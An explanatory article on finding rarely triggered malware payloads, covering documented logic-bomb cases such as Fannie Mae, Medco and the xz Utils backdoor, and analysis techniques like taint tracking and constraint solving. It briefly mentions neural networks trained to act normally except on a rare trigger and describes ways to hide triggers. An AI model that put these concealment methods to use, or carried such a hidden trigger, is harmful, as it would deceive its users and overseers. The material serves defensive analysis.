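# Finding rarely triggered payloads in malware, and hidden triggers in neural networks

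## What is a rarely triggered payload, and why do ordinary runs miss it?

Malware is software that an attacker uses to do harm. It includes viruses, worms, Trojan horses and bots, which let someone control an infected computer remotely. Much malware acts as soon as it runs, but some installs itself, perhaps spreads, and then does its damage only on a certain date, on a certain machine or after a certain command. Anyone who tests such a program without meeting that condition will see little wrong with it. Similarly, people can train a neural network to behave normally except when its input contains a rare trigger.

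The payload of a malicious program is the part that does the harm. The trigger condition is the test that must be true before the payload runs, and a trigger value is a specific input that makes it true. If a program attacks in the first week of April, the condition is "the date lies between 1 and 7 April", and 3 April is one value. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues treat the condition as a compact description of all the values that work. An analyst may find a value through a lucky run without learning the condition, or extract an exact formula for the condition from the code without knowing an input that satisfies it.

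A logic bomb is code that stays dormant until a trigger condition holds. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also requires that someone put the code there on purpose, so a bug that surfaces only on 29 February is not a logic bomb, even if it looks like one to a tester. A time bomb is a logic bomb whose condition is a date or a delay. Salem points out in *GoldRusher* that trial software also checks the date before it switches features off, so waiting for a date does not prove malice. But Salem finds it hard to imagine an honest program with code that runs only at noon on 1 April.

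### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in where the deciding value comes from, and so in what an analyst would have to fake.

The simplest trigger is the date or time. Michelangelo, a virus for MS-DOS computers, overwrote the disk's boot record and file tables on any 6 March, according to a 1992 CERT Coordination Center advisory. It never displayed a message. On every other day, it only occupied about 2 kilobytes of memory (Los Angeles Times, 1992) and, from there, infected any floppy disk the user put in. A delay has the same effect as a date. If a program sleeps for an hour before running its payload, a four-minute test ends too early to observe it.

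Other triggers depend on the machine. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda's *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* describes Kriz, a Windows virus that looks for a file named KRIZED.TT6 in the system folder. According to the paper, if the file is missing, Kriz copies itself there and exits, and malicious behaviour appears only when the file is already present. F-Secure, an antivirus company, identifies the file as an infected copy of a core Windows library, which Windows swaps in for the original at the next start. The payload that overwrites the files on every available drive also requires the date to be 25 December, so an analyst who planted the file in July would see an active virus but no destruction.

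A third group reacts to what a user types or opens, or to what a file contains. Perfect Keylogger, a commercial program, starts recording keystrokes when the active window's title contains a chosen word. Some spyware does the same when a web address contains one.

The last kind of trigger is a remote command. The bot rxBot joins a chat channel and compares each line it receives with a list of keywords, one of which makes it collect the licence keys of installed software. Salem's scheme has three classes (temporal, environment-based and secret-based), none of them specifically for remote commands. Remote commands should have their own class, because the trigger value is on the attacker's machine and the attacker may not have sent it yet when the analyst runs the sample.

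Moser and colleagues analyzed 308 malware samples that an antivirus company had collected in the wild, with no pre-selection. Of these, 134 read the current time, 134 read from the network, and 79 checked whether some file existed. In 172 samples, at least one input from the sources they monitored determined which path the program took. So at most 172 samples contained logic bombs triggered by those sources. The true number is probably lower, because many samples only looked for a marker showing that another copy of the same program was already running, and quit if they found it.

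### Branches, blocks and paths

Analysts can study a suspicious program through static analysis, which inspects the code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program and records what it does. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated and often virtual machine where the sample can do no lasting damage. Static analysis can in principle cover all of the code, including the parts that rarely run. But analysts seldom have the source code, and malware authors often pack their programs, so that the real instructions appear in memory only after the program has started. There are also too many samples to read by hand. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) reports that McAfee alone received an average of 12,300 new ones a day in 2008. Analysts therefore run most samples automatically in a sandbox.

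What a run can miss is easiest to see in a small program. This one follows an example by Brumley and colleagues, who modelled it on the MyDoom worm:

```
now = read_clock()
if now.day == 9:
    if now.hour == 10:
        if now.month == 11:
            if now.minute == 6:
                attack()
exit()
```

Each `if` is a branch, a point where a test determines which way the program goes. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that the program can enter only at the top and leave only at the bottom, so if the first instruction runs, the rest follow. This program has six basic blocks: the clock reading with the first test, each of the other three tests, the attack, and the exit. A path is one complete sequence of branch outcomes. This program has five paths, because it can fail at any of the four tests or pass them all. The trigger condition is that all four tests succeed, and the only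 trigger value is 10:06 on 9 November.

Code coverage is the share of a program's instructions, blocks or branches that a set of runs has executed. On most days of the year, the program above executes two of its six blocks, the first and the last. If it starts at 10:05 on 9 November, it executes every block except the one containing the attack, so the test looks thorough, with five of six blocks covered.

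### What a sandbox run leaves out

Sandbox runs are short. For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues wrote a harmless probe that reported back over the internet at regular intervals. They submitted it to VirusTotal, which shares files with many security companies, and to other online sandboxes. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. Another four tampered with the probe's sleep calls to shorten the wait, and the remaining five ran it several times, for two or three minutes each time.

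Running malware for longer would probably reveal few of the payloads that ordinary runs miss. Küchler and colleagues tested 100,000 samples and found that 98% of the basic blocks that ran at all had run within the first two minutes. Sleep calls made a marked difference to only about 3% of samples. In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled how new information arrives during a run and reached a similar result. They estimated that the probability of learning anything more is 0.092 after three minutes and 0.074 after five.

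Yet the runs that Küchler and colleagues measured covered only about 10% to 40% of the code. Some of the rest is surely error handling and other routine code rather than payload, but longer runs under the same conditions would still have missed most of the program. For example, a virus that waits for 6 March will not release its payload in a June test, whether the test lasts two minutes or ten. The flat curve justifies a company's decision to stop after two minutes, but it is poor evidence that the company has seen everything the program can do.

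Records from real computers show how much malware's behavior depends on the conditions it runs under. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, by Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, studied 7.6 million execution traces recorded during ordinary use of 5.4 million Windows machines. The number of actions a program performed varied six times as much from machine to machine for malware as for benign software, and the number of files it created varied fifteen times as much. The worm Ramnit, for example, creates many system objects when it runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, because it uses a certain exploit only under those conditions. Not all of this variation comes from triggers in the strict sense, since a crash or a missing component also changes what a program does. The study would miss malware built for a single victim, because every sample in it had run on at least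 ten machines.

### The odds of a lucky run

A tester could change the conditions at random and hope to trigger the payload. Brumley and colleagues call this hopelessly inefficient, and simple arithmetic confirms it, with some exceptions.

A year of 365 days has 365 × 24 × 60 = 525,600 minutes. If a payload fires in one of them and the program reads the clock once, a run at a random moment meets it with probability 1 in 525,600. If the program keeps checking throughout a four-minute run, the odds improve to about 1 in 105,000. With probability p per run, the chance of at least one hit in n independent runs is

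1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which reaches one half when n is about 0.69/p. For the single minute that makes roughly 364,000 runs.

This is a lot of work for one sample, but it is feasible. An analyst who suspects that the payload depends on the clock can run the sample with the clock set to each minute of the year in turn. At two minutes per run, a thousand machines would finish in under 18 hours. Michelangelo would need only 366 runs, one for each possible date. But the analyst must first suspect the clock, for one sample among the hundreds of thousands that arrive each day. One variant of the NetSky worm attacked only between 6 and 9 in the morning on 26 February 2004, so a machine with a correct clock can no longer trigger the attack.

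Comparisons with a number are much harder to trigger by chance. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* gives the standard example, a branch that opens only if a 32-bit input equals 10. A random input has a 1 in 2³² chance of opening it, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. An even chance of a hit takes some 3 billion runs, and at two minutes each a single machine would need more than 11,000 years. If an analyst can isolate the right piece of code and test it 10,000 times a second, trying every value takes five days, which is practical. But if the malware author adds a second 32-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and trying them all at the same rate takes 58 million years.

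Probabilities multiply in this way whenever the program requires several independent conditions at once. A payload that needs both the right minute of the year and the right 32-bit value triggers in about 1 in 2.3 × 10¹⁵ random runs. The odds are this low because random inputs are chosen without looking at the program. The constant 10 appears in the comparison, so a tool that reads the comparison can solve for the input instead of guessing it.

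Salem looks for code that rarely runs, since it may be hidden. GoldRusher executes a program at least 30 times on sampled inputs and marks the functions and basic blocks that run less often than a threshold, such as 5%. In 100 small artificial programs, it marked every hidden segment. It also identified the trigger itself in all the programs with a date trigger and in about 68% of those with a secret value. The test was easy because the programs contained little besides the hidden code and its trigger. A sandbox run of ordinary malware leaves 60% to 90% of the code unexecuted, so the same rule would probably mark most of the program.

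### Why no tool can settle every case

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether its payload can run. This follows from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No procedure can do that correctly for every program.

To find out whether any harmless computation P stops, we could write a new program that runs P and then a payload. The payload runs exactly when P stops, so if the perfect tool existed, we could use it on the new program to determine whether P stops. No procedure can determine this for every P, so the perfect tool cannot exist. Brumley and colleagues and Salem both rely on this reduction.

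A simple program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and attack when it finds one. The payload can run only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, a question mathematicians could not settle for more than 250 years after Goldbach raised it. The theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite and a tool could in principle check every state the machine can be in. In practice there are far too many states to check. The 2,048 bytes that Michelangelo took up can hold 2 to the power of 16,384 different contents, a number with 4,933 digits.

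But the theorem only rules out a tool that is right about all programs. A tool can still exist that sometimes gives up, or that handles date checks but fails on number theory, and malware writers mostly use date checks. Brumley and colleagues tried their own tool on four real programs, in which between 2 and 14 branches depended on the trigger input, and it found all the known triggers in under half an hour per program. Four programs with documented triggers are a small and easy sample, and Brumley and colleagues concede that attackers can make code arbitrarily hard to analyse. An attacker can do this without relying on number theory, by comparing a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored value, which takes one line of code, or by going further and encrypting the payload so that the trigger value is also the key.

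## How were real time bombs and logic bombs discovered?

Most time bombs and logic bombs were discovered without anyone looking for them. Only two of the nine well-documented cases below were discovered by people who set out to read suspect code, and in one of those the payload had already run. Six cases involve insiders, meaning employees or contractors who planted code in the systems they worked on. The other three involve software that was distributed to many customers.

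| Case | Trigger condition | Time in place | How it came to light | Had it gone off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Engineering, 1996 | First login after 30 July 1996 | At least 3 weeks | Damage | Yes |
| UBS PaineWebber, 2002 | 4 March 2002, 9:30 a.m. | At least 10 days | Damage | Yes |
| Siemens, 2014–2016 | A series of dates | About 2 years | Damage, then the author's absence | Yes, repeatedly |
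| Medco, 2003–2005 | 23 April 2004, later 23 April 2005 | 15 months | Accident | No, it failed once |
| Fannie Mae, 2008 | 31 January 2009 | 5 days | Accident | No |
| Eaton, 2019 | The author's user account is disabled | At least 5 weeks | Side effect of his other code | Yes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | A command signed with the attacker's private key | 5 weeks | Side effect (slow logins) | No known use |
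| Newag trains, 2022 | Standstill, location, date and others | Unknown | Code reading, after trains stopped | Yes |
| NuGet packages, 2025 | Dates in 2027 and 2028 | Roughly 1 to 2 years | Code reading | Not those with a future date |

For the insider cases, the main sources are court papers and prosecutors' press releases, which describe the crime in more detail than the detection.

### Found after the damage

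Tim Lloyd ran the computer network at Omega Engineering's factory in Bridgeport, New Jersey, until the company dismissed him on 10 July 1996. On 31 July the central file server would not start, and the programs that controlled the manufacturing machines were gone. Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* reports that Omega lost more than $10 million, spent another $2 million on reprogramming, and eventually laid off 80 employees.

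The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Lloyd* (2001) describes how a data-recovery specialist, Greg Olson, found the cause by searching a copy of the server's disk. He found six lines of commands. The first was a date, 30 July 1996. The others logged in to the server, deleted everything on it and purged the deleted files so that nobody could restore them. The first person to log in after that date set them off. Olson also found three similar strings with dates in February, April and May of that year, so Lloyd had probably been testing his time bomb for months on a server that other people used every day.

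Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, did the same thing on a larger scale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), he built the program between about November 2001 and February 2002 and placed it on some 1,000 of the company's roughly 1,500 networked branch-office computers. He resigned on 22 February, angry about his bonus. Ten days later, at 9:30 on a Monday morning, when the New York stock market opens, the program began deleting files. He had also spent about $21,762 on options that would pay out if the parent company's share price fell before 15 March, but the price held and he lost the money.

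Nobody at UBS appears to have seen the code before it ran. Investigators worked backwards from the damage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006), an expert witness testified at the trial that Duronio's user account had created, modified and distributed the program, and there was a direct link to his home computer. Assessing and repairing the damage cost more than $3 million.

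Damage does not always lead to discovery, though. David Tinley, a contractor, wrote programs for a Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, and from about 2014 he built in logic bombs that made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and called Tinley in to fix the problem, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). The problem came back about every three months (Signorini, 2019, *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in logic bomb case*), which makes around eight malfunctions over two years.

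The scheme ended in May 2016 because Tinley was out of town when the programs failed. SecurityWeek, citing the legal news service Law360, reports that they were spreadsheets for managing orders, which Tinley had locked with a password. The code was not hard to read, but only he could open it. Since he could not come in, he gave the password to Siemens staff, who found the logic bombs.

### Found by accident

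Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer, on the afternoon of 24 October 2008. He kept his network access until late that evening and used it to plant a script that would run on 31 January 2009. BetaNews' *Fannie Mae dodges a contractor's logic bomb* (2009) lists the script's steps in the order given in the FBI's affidavit. The script would first disable the monitoring system, then block logins and clear the logs. It would then overwrite the data on every server with zeros, destroy the backup software, and power the servers off so that nobody could restart them remotely. The affidavit gives the number of servers as about 4,000, and prosecutors later said almost 5,000.

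Makwana hid the script at the bottom of a legitimate one, below about a page of blank lines. Prince (2009) reports in *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* that the legitimate script ran every morning at nine to check the connections between the servers and their storage. Five days later, on 29 October, another engineer noticed that the file continued after its apparent end. Network Computing reports that, according to the affidavit, he found the script by accident. Staff then locked down the servers to search for anything else and found Makwana's account in the access logs.

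That left 94 days before the trigger date. Until then, the morning check would have kept working normally, so watching the script run would not have revealed the bomb. The page of blank lines was a crude hiding place and would have concealed little from a program analyst, since anyone who scrolls far enough gets past it. In *United States v. Rajendrasinh Makwana* (2011), the Fourth Circuit still held that the way Makwana got into the server, together with his efforts to hide the code and his link to it, was "unambiguously sophisticated". The court was applying a legal standard for sentencing to the scheme as a whole.

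The bomb at Medco Health Solutions, a company that manages prescriptions, lasted much longer. Yung-Hsun Lin, a systems administrator, feared he would lose his job when Medco separated from its parent company. In early October 2003 he planted code to wipe more than 70 servers on 23 April 2004, his birthday. Pharmacists used one of the databases on those servers to check whether a patient's medicines conflicted with one another. Lin kept his job but left the code in place.

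The bomb failed to go off on 23 April 2004 because of an error in the code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer "Logic Bomb"* (2006). Lin allegedly corrected the error that September and reset the date to 23 April 2005. On 1 January 2005 a colleague investigating a system error came across the code inside other scripts, and Medco's security staff disabled it. It had been in place for 15 months and, according to the department's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (2008), was disguised to make it hard to find. The department does not say whether the bomb had caused the system error. If it had, the Medco case belongs in the next group.

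Lin's mistake could also have misled a tester. Suppose someone had suspected a time bomb in the summer of 2004 and run the scripts on a test machine with the clock set to 23 April. The trigger condition would have been met, but the data would have survived because of the error. The tester could easily have concluded that the code was harmless, a few weeks before Lin repaired it. Reading the code would have been safer, because the scripts were written to wipe the servers, even though the error prevented it.

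### Found through a side effect

Davis Lu was a software developer at the power-management company Eaton. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he began to sabotage the company's systems. One piece of his code kept creating new threads (strands of work inside a program) without ending them, until the server crashed. Another deleted colleagues' profile files. A third was a logic bomb that would lock out everybody else if Lu's account was disabled in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

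The parts of Lu's code that caused obvious disruption exposed him. On 4 August 2019 production servers crashed, and the company found unauthorised code while looking for the cause, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* adds that engineers traced the crashes to Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access, which also held the kill switch. Without the crashes, they would have had little reason to look there.

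The switch still went off on 9 September 2019, when the company placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. Thousands of users around the world lost access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. The department does not say whether the engineers had found the switch by 9 September. If they had, they failed to disarm it; if not, the company unknowingly set it off by taking the normal precaution against an employee it suspected. Testing with a changed clock would not have revealed this bomb, because its trigger did not depend on the date.

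The xz Utils backdoor of 2024 was far more elaborate in design, but it was also discovered through a side effect. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed patches to the project, gained the trust of its overworked maintainer and became a co-maintainer. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH in a way that loads the xz library, liblzma, into the same process, although OpenSSH itself does not need xz.

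The attacker split up the code so that reviewers wouldn't see all of it together. He or she hid the compiled part, in compressed form, in files that looked like test data for the decompressor, where damaged and unreadable content is normal. The complete instructions for unpacking it were only in the release archives, not in the public repository where other developers would read changes. These instructions added the backdoor only when someone built a Debian- or Red Hat-style package for 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux machines. Once installed, the code checked that it was running inside the OpenSSH server and stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging settings.

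If all of this held, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH calls when checking a login key. An attacker could then hide a command in the key they presented. The backdoor ran the command only if it carried a valid digital signature, a number that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can produce. Everyone else's logins worked as usual. An analyst who has read the code therefore knows the exact trigger condition but cannot produce a value that meets it.

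Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer who worked at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while measuring small changes in the database's speed on a test version of Debian. He wanted the machine to be otherwise idle, but noticed that the OpenSSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time, even for login attempts that failed immediately. He reported to the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that an attempt took about 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, showed that the extra time was spent in liblzma but could not identify the function responsible. Freund then remembered odd memory errors that another checking tool had reported after an update a few weeks earlier. He followed both clues to the release archive and read its build instructions.

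This was 34 days after the first infected release. The new versions had reached test and fast-moving editions of several distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run, and no attacker is known to have used the backdoor. Freund needed skill and persistence to trace the half-second delay to the archive, but he was lucky that there was a delay to notice. It came from the set-up code, which found and replaced functions whenever the server started a process for a new connection, rather than from the trigger or the payload. Faster set-up code would probably not have caused a noticeable delay.

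### Found by reading the code

In 2022 a Polish repair company, SPS, had a contract to overhaul Impuls trains built by the manufacturer Newag. After the overhaul, the trains would not move, although every component seemed to work. SPS hired Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz from Dragon Sector, a Polish team that enters hacking competitions. They extracted the software from the trains' control computers and compared the memory of a working train with that of a stuck one. A few stored values differed, and the team got the trains running again by changing them. Then they worked through the machine code to find out what had set those values.

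They presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2023. One version of the software locked a train that had stood still for ten days, as a train in a workshop does. Another contained the map coordinates of several repair workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and locked a train that had spent time at one of them. Other conditions for locking were a replaced component or a million kilometres travelled. In some versions, pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock. The team found locks in most of the roughly thirty trains they examined.

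One train's code was supposed to report a compressor fault from 21 November 2021 onwards, but it compared the day, month and year separately. It required a day of at least 21, a month of at least 11 and a year of at least 2021, so the condition was true only in the last ten days of November and the last eleven of December. It was false on 5 January 2022, for example, because 5 is less than 21. A tester who picked a random date after the intended start would have missed the trigger about 94% of the time.

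Newag denies putting the locks into the software and has sued both SPS and the three researchers. Dragon Sector's analysis is much stronger evidence of what the code does than of who wrote it. The case also shows how much a visible failure helps an analyst. The team knew that something in the control computer was keeping the trains from moving, and they could compare a working train with a broken one.

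The NuGet case is the only one of the nine in which people found date-triggered payloads by looking for malicious code, without an accident or damage prompting the search. NuGet is a public library of ready-made components for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET platform. In November 2025 Socket, a company that scans such libraries, reported nine malicious packages that a user called shanhai666 had published in 2023 and 2024. People had downloaded them nearly 9,500 times. The packages worked as advertised, and most of their code was ordinary.

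Several of the packages handled database queries. Starting in August 2027 or November 2028, depending on the package, each query would have a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program. A program would have only about an 11% chance of making ten queries without a shutdown. Random crashes look like ordinary unreliability, and by 2027 the developer who had installed the package might well no longer be working on the program. Another package, Sharp7Extend, communicated with Siemens industrial controllers and could crash the program from the start. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also made about 80% of the commands it sent to the controller fail without an error message.

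Socket found the dated payloads about 21 months before the first could have run. It could do this because the code was public and the company checks packages without waiting for complaints. Fannie Mae and Medco had no comparable routine for checking their own administrators' scripts, or at least none that caught these two scripts.

### The part that automated path exploration played

None of the published accounts credits automated path exploration, in which a tool runs a program along many of its paths by calculating the input each branch needs or by forcing the program to take the branch. Socket's scanning is automated, but it examines a package's code for suspicious features (see "Can a logic bomb be recognised by reading the code?"). The people who solved the other cases used disk searches, access logs, a profiler, a disassembler and direct observation.

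This is weak evidence against path exploration, because nobody seems to have tried it in these cases. At Fannie Mae, Medco and UBS, the code was among the company's own trusted scripts, which no one submits to a malware laboratory. Most path-exploration tools work on compiled programs, but Makwana's and Lin's bombs were scripts and Tinley's were in spreadsheets. Such a tool would also have added little once someone had a reason to open the right file, because the date was in plain text next to the commands that would delete the data.

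A tool that treats the clock as an unknown might have been more useful for the distributed software. It should be able to reach a payload behind a comparison with a date in 2027, and it would have handled Newag's faulty date test better than a tester who picks dates. With xz Utils, it could at best have shown that a branch exists behind the signature check. It could not have computed a valid signature, so an analyst would have had to read the code or force the program to take the branch to learn what the branch does.

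### The bombs that nobody found

All nine cases are on record because someone found the code, so we can infer little from them about how many logic bombs exist or what a typical one looks like. A bomb that deletes the files on a thousand computers prompts an investigation, but one that never goes off is investigated only if someone happens to find it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose that there are 100 logic bombs, that 50 go off and lead to an investigation, and that colleagues find one in ten of the other 50 by chance. The record then contains 55 cases, and the bomb went off in 91% of them, although only half of all bombs did. The record would be the same if there were 500 bombs that did not go off and colleagues found one in a hundred of them, so the recorded cases alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

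It is easy to imagine how the known bombs could have gone undiscovered. If Lin had never corrected his error and his colleague had not been investigating a fault on New Year's Day, the code might have stayed on Medco's servers until the company replaced them. If Lu had stayed at Eaton on good terms, nobody would have disabled his account. If Tinley had been in town in May 2016, Siemens might have kept treating his work as ordinary unreliable software.

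A company must also report what it finds, and a prosecutor must take the case. The US Attorney for New Jersey praised Medco for reporting quickly to the government and called this the kind of cooperation his office needs, which suggests that he could not count on it. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Justice said the Medco case was that office's third prosecution of an administrator for a logic bomb in five years, after those of Duronio and Lloyd. Three of the six insider cases come from this one state. New Jersey may have had more saboteurs than other states, but it is at least as likely that its companies and prosecutors brought more of them to court.

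The record probably also overrepresents time bombs, because the trigger date always arrives and a working bomb is eventually exposed. A payload designed to run only on one particular machine may never run anywhere else. Researchers know of Gauss, a spy program with an encrypted payload that nobody has publicly decrypted, because its other components were active on thousands of computers. A program with only such a payload would have given them much less to find.

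## How can the input that opens a hidden branch be computed?

### Moving the clock

An analyst who suspects a time bomb can start by changing the clock. FireEye's patent *Detecting delayed activation malware using a run-time monitoring agent and time-dilation logic* describes a sandbox that does this automatically. When the sample requests the current time, the sandbox returns one considerably later than the real time. This should expose a program that waits until some date and stays active from then on. It is less useful against a payload that runs on only one day, because the false date would have to match it.

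*Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) explains why running a test machine's clock fast, so that every date comes up, can fail to trigger a payload. The Kama Sutra worm deletes files on the third day of every month, but it checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects the machine or the machine restarts. If an analyst infects a test machine on 1 January and squeezes the following year into an hour, the worm checks the date on 1 January, does nothing, and never checks again. Malware can also easily detect a very fast clock, and if a payload does run, the analyst still does not know which condition triggered it.

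Crandall and colleagues therefore changed the clock only slightly, to find where the computer keeps the time. They ran Windows and Linux in a virtual machine and sped up or slowed down its clock by up to about 35%, in four stages of about eight seconds each. Then they looked for memory locations that the system updated more often when the clock sped up and less often when it slowed down. In Windows they found a counter of 100-nanosecond steps since 1 January 1601, which the system uses to calculate the date. They then followed every value that a program derived from the counter and recorded each comparison that used one.

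They tried this on six worms. In Code Red they found comparisons with 20 and 28, which match published accounts that the worm spread until the 20th of the month and then attacked the White House's internet address until the 28th. They also found checks on the day of the month in Blaster.E, Klez.A and MyParty.A, but could not recover the checks on the month or the year. Date routines typically find the year with a loop that subtracts the length of each year in turn from a count of days. The result depends on how many times the loop ran, and the tool recorded only direct calculations.

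The tool found nothing useful for the other two worms, Kama Sutra and Sober.X. Changing the computer's clock would not have worked on Sober.X either, because it gets the date from time servers on the internet. Crandall and colleagues showed that an analyst can trace a date check back to the clock. They did not have an automatic detector, because they did several steps by hand, including separating the worms' comparisons from those of Windows.

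### Following the input to the branch

Moser and colleagues' tool runs the program in whatever environment is available. When a branch depends on something the program has read, the tool changes that input instead of trying to create the right conditions.

The tool relies on taint tracking, which labels data from chosen sources and follows the labels wherever the sample copies the data or calculates with it. Every byte that the sample reads from a file, the network or the clock gets its own label, as does the result when it checks whether a certain file exists or whether another copy of itself is running. The sample runs in an emulator, which imitates a whole PC, and the tool keeps a second "shadow" memory that records which label each byte of the emulated memory carries.

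When a branch depends on a labelled value, the tool saves a snapshot of the program's memory, the processor's registers, the labels and the conditions collected so far. The program then continues down the branch that the actual input leads to. Once it tries to exit, crashes or has run for 20 seconds, the tool restores the latest snapshot, changes the input so that the test has the opposite outcome, and resumes the program. Because the tool always restores the latest snapshot first, it explores everything behind the most recent branch before returning to an earlier one, an order called depth-first search.

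Moser and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a program like this one:

```
x = read_input()
if x > 0:
    if x < 2:
        print("ok")
exit()
```

Suppose the program reads the number 2. The search then goes as follows.

1. The test x > 0 succeeds. The tool saves snapshot A and records the condition x > 0.
2. The test x < 2 fails. The tool saves snapshot B and records x ≥ 2. The program is about to exit.
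3. The tool restores B and now requires x < 2. Since it must also respect the recorded condition x > 0, it needs a whole number with 0 < x < 2. The only one is x = 1. It writes 1 into x, and the program prints "ok".
4. The tool restores A and requires x ≤ 0. It picks any such number, and the program exits without printing.

The formula 0 < x < 2 is a path constraint, the condition an input must satisfy for the program to follow a given path. To find a number that fits, the tool uses a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying every formula in a set or shows that there are none. The formula is the trigger condition along that path and the solution, 1, is a trigger value, so the analyst gets both from the same step.

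### Changing the input everywhere

The tool often has to overwrite x in more than one place. Suppose a program reads a number, passes a copy to a function that exits unless the copy equals 5,384, and then prints the original. If the program has read 0 and the tool changes only the copy, the program passes the check and prints 0, which could never happen in a real run. The tool therefore keeps an index of all the memory locations that carry each label and overwrites them together.

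For calculated values, copying the new number everywhere would be wrong, because the results differ from the input. The tool gives each result a new label and records the formula that connects it to the old one. For example, a program may read two characters of text and convert them into a number n. If c₁ and c₂ are the codes of the characters, and 48 is the code of the character "0", the conversion is

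n = 10 × (c₁ − 48) + (c₂ − 48).

If a later test requires n = 82, the solver looks for two codes that satisfy this equation. Earlier tests in the conversion restrict both codes to values from 48 to 57, the codes for the digits 0 to 9. The only solution is c₁ = 56 and c₂ = 50, the characters "8" and "2". The tool writes these characters into the text and updates every intermediate result to match.

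This works because the formula is linear, meaning it only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. Moser and colleagues' tool cannot handle any other kind. Suppose a program combines its input with 5 by "exclusive or", an operation on individual bits, and checks whether the result is 12. A person can work out by hand that the input must be 9, but the tool leaves the branch unexplored because it cannot work out how to update the related values. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that a malware author could exploit this, and suggest that an analyst treat many such unsolvable branches as a warning sign.

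Snapshots also do not cover anything outside the program. If a bot sent a message, went back to a snapshot and sent the message again, the server would receive it twice and probably break off the connection. The tool avoids this by never contacting other machines. It reports to the program that every connection and message succeeded, and returns random characters whenever the program reads from the network.

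### What the search found in real malware

The random characters are enough to explore rxBot, the bot that waits for commands in a chat channel. Its command loop compares the first word of each line with "crash", then "getcdkeys", then "driveinfo", and so on. Because the characters carry labels, the tool can explore every comparison as a branch. On each path, it replaces the random text with one command and records what the bot does next. Moser and colleagues note that bots of the time often accepted more than 100 commands, which made reading the code by hand slow.

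The search can make a similar substitution with dates. In the code that Moser and colleagues print, the Blaster worm reads the day and month as text, converts them into numbers, and floods a server with traffic if the day is above 15 and the month is at least 8. An ordinary run on 1 January would not trigger this attack. The tool first changes the day to a number above 15, so that the program reaches the test on the month, and then changes the month to 8 or later.

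Moser and colleagues summarise this condition as "after the 15th of August", but the code's condition, taken literally, is narrower. It is false on 3 September, because 3 is not above 15, and it holds on only 78 days of the year. Crandall and colleagues cite published reports that the variant Blaster.E joins the two parts with "or", so that the worm attacks from September to December, and from the 16th onwards in every other month. That condition holds on 245 days of an ordinary year. The two variants may differ, or one of the accounts may be wrong. An analyst could determine which version is right from path constraints computed from the sample itself, but not from a single date that works.

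Of Moser and colleagues' 308 samples, 229 read at least one of the tracked inputs, and in 172 such an input determined the execution path. For those 172, Moser and colleagues compared the number of basic blocks executed during the whole search with the number executed in a single ordinary run.

| Increase in basic blocks executed | Samples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 21 |
| 10% to 50% | 71 |
| 50% to 200% | 37 |
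| More than 200% | 43 |

The search increased coverage by more than 10% in 151 samples, or 49% of the full set. Moser and colleagues conclude that almost half of the malware in circulation contains significant hidden functionality. This conclusion is stronger than the results support, because coverage counts blocks of code, not harmful actions. They attribute most of the gains below 10% to error handling, which may also explain some of the larger gains.

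The largest increase was 3,414%, for the worm Plexus.B, which means the search executed about 35 times as many blocks as the ordinary run. Plexus.B runs its payload only if its own file name contains "upu.exe", and the researchers had uploaded it under a different name. The search did find the payload, but the percentage is so large mainly because the ordinary run executed so little code. Anyone who knew the condition could have achieved the same effect by renaming the file.

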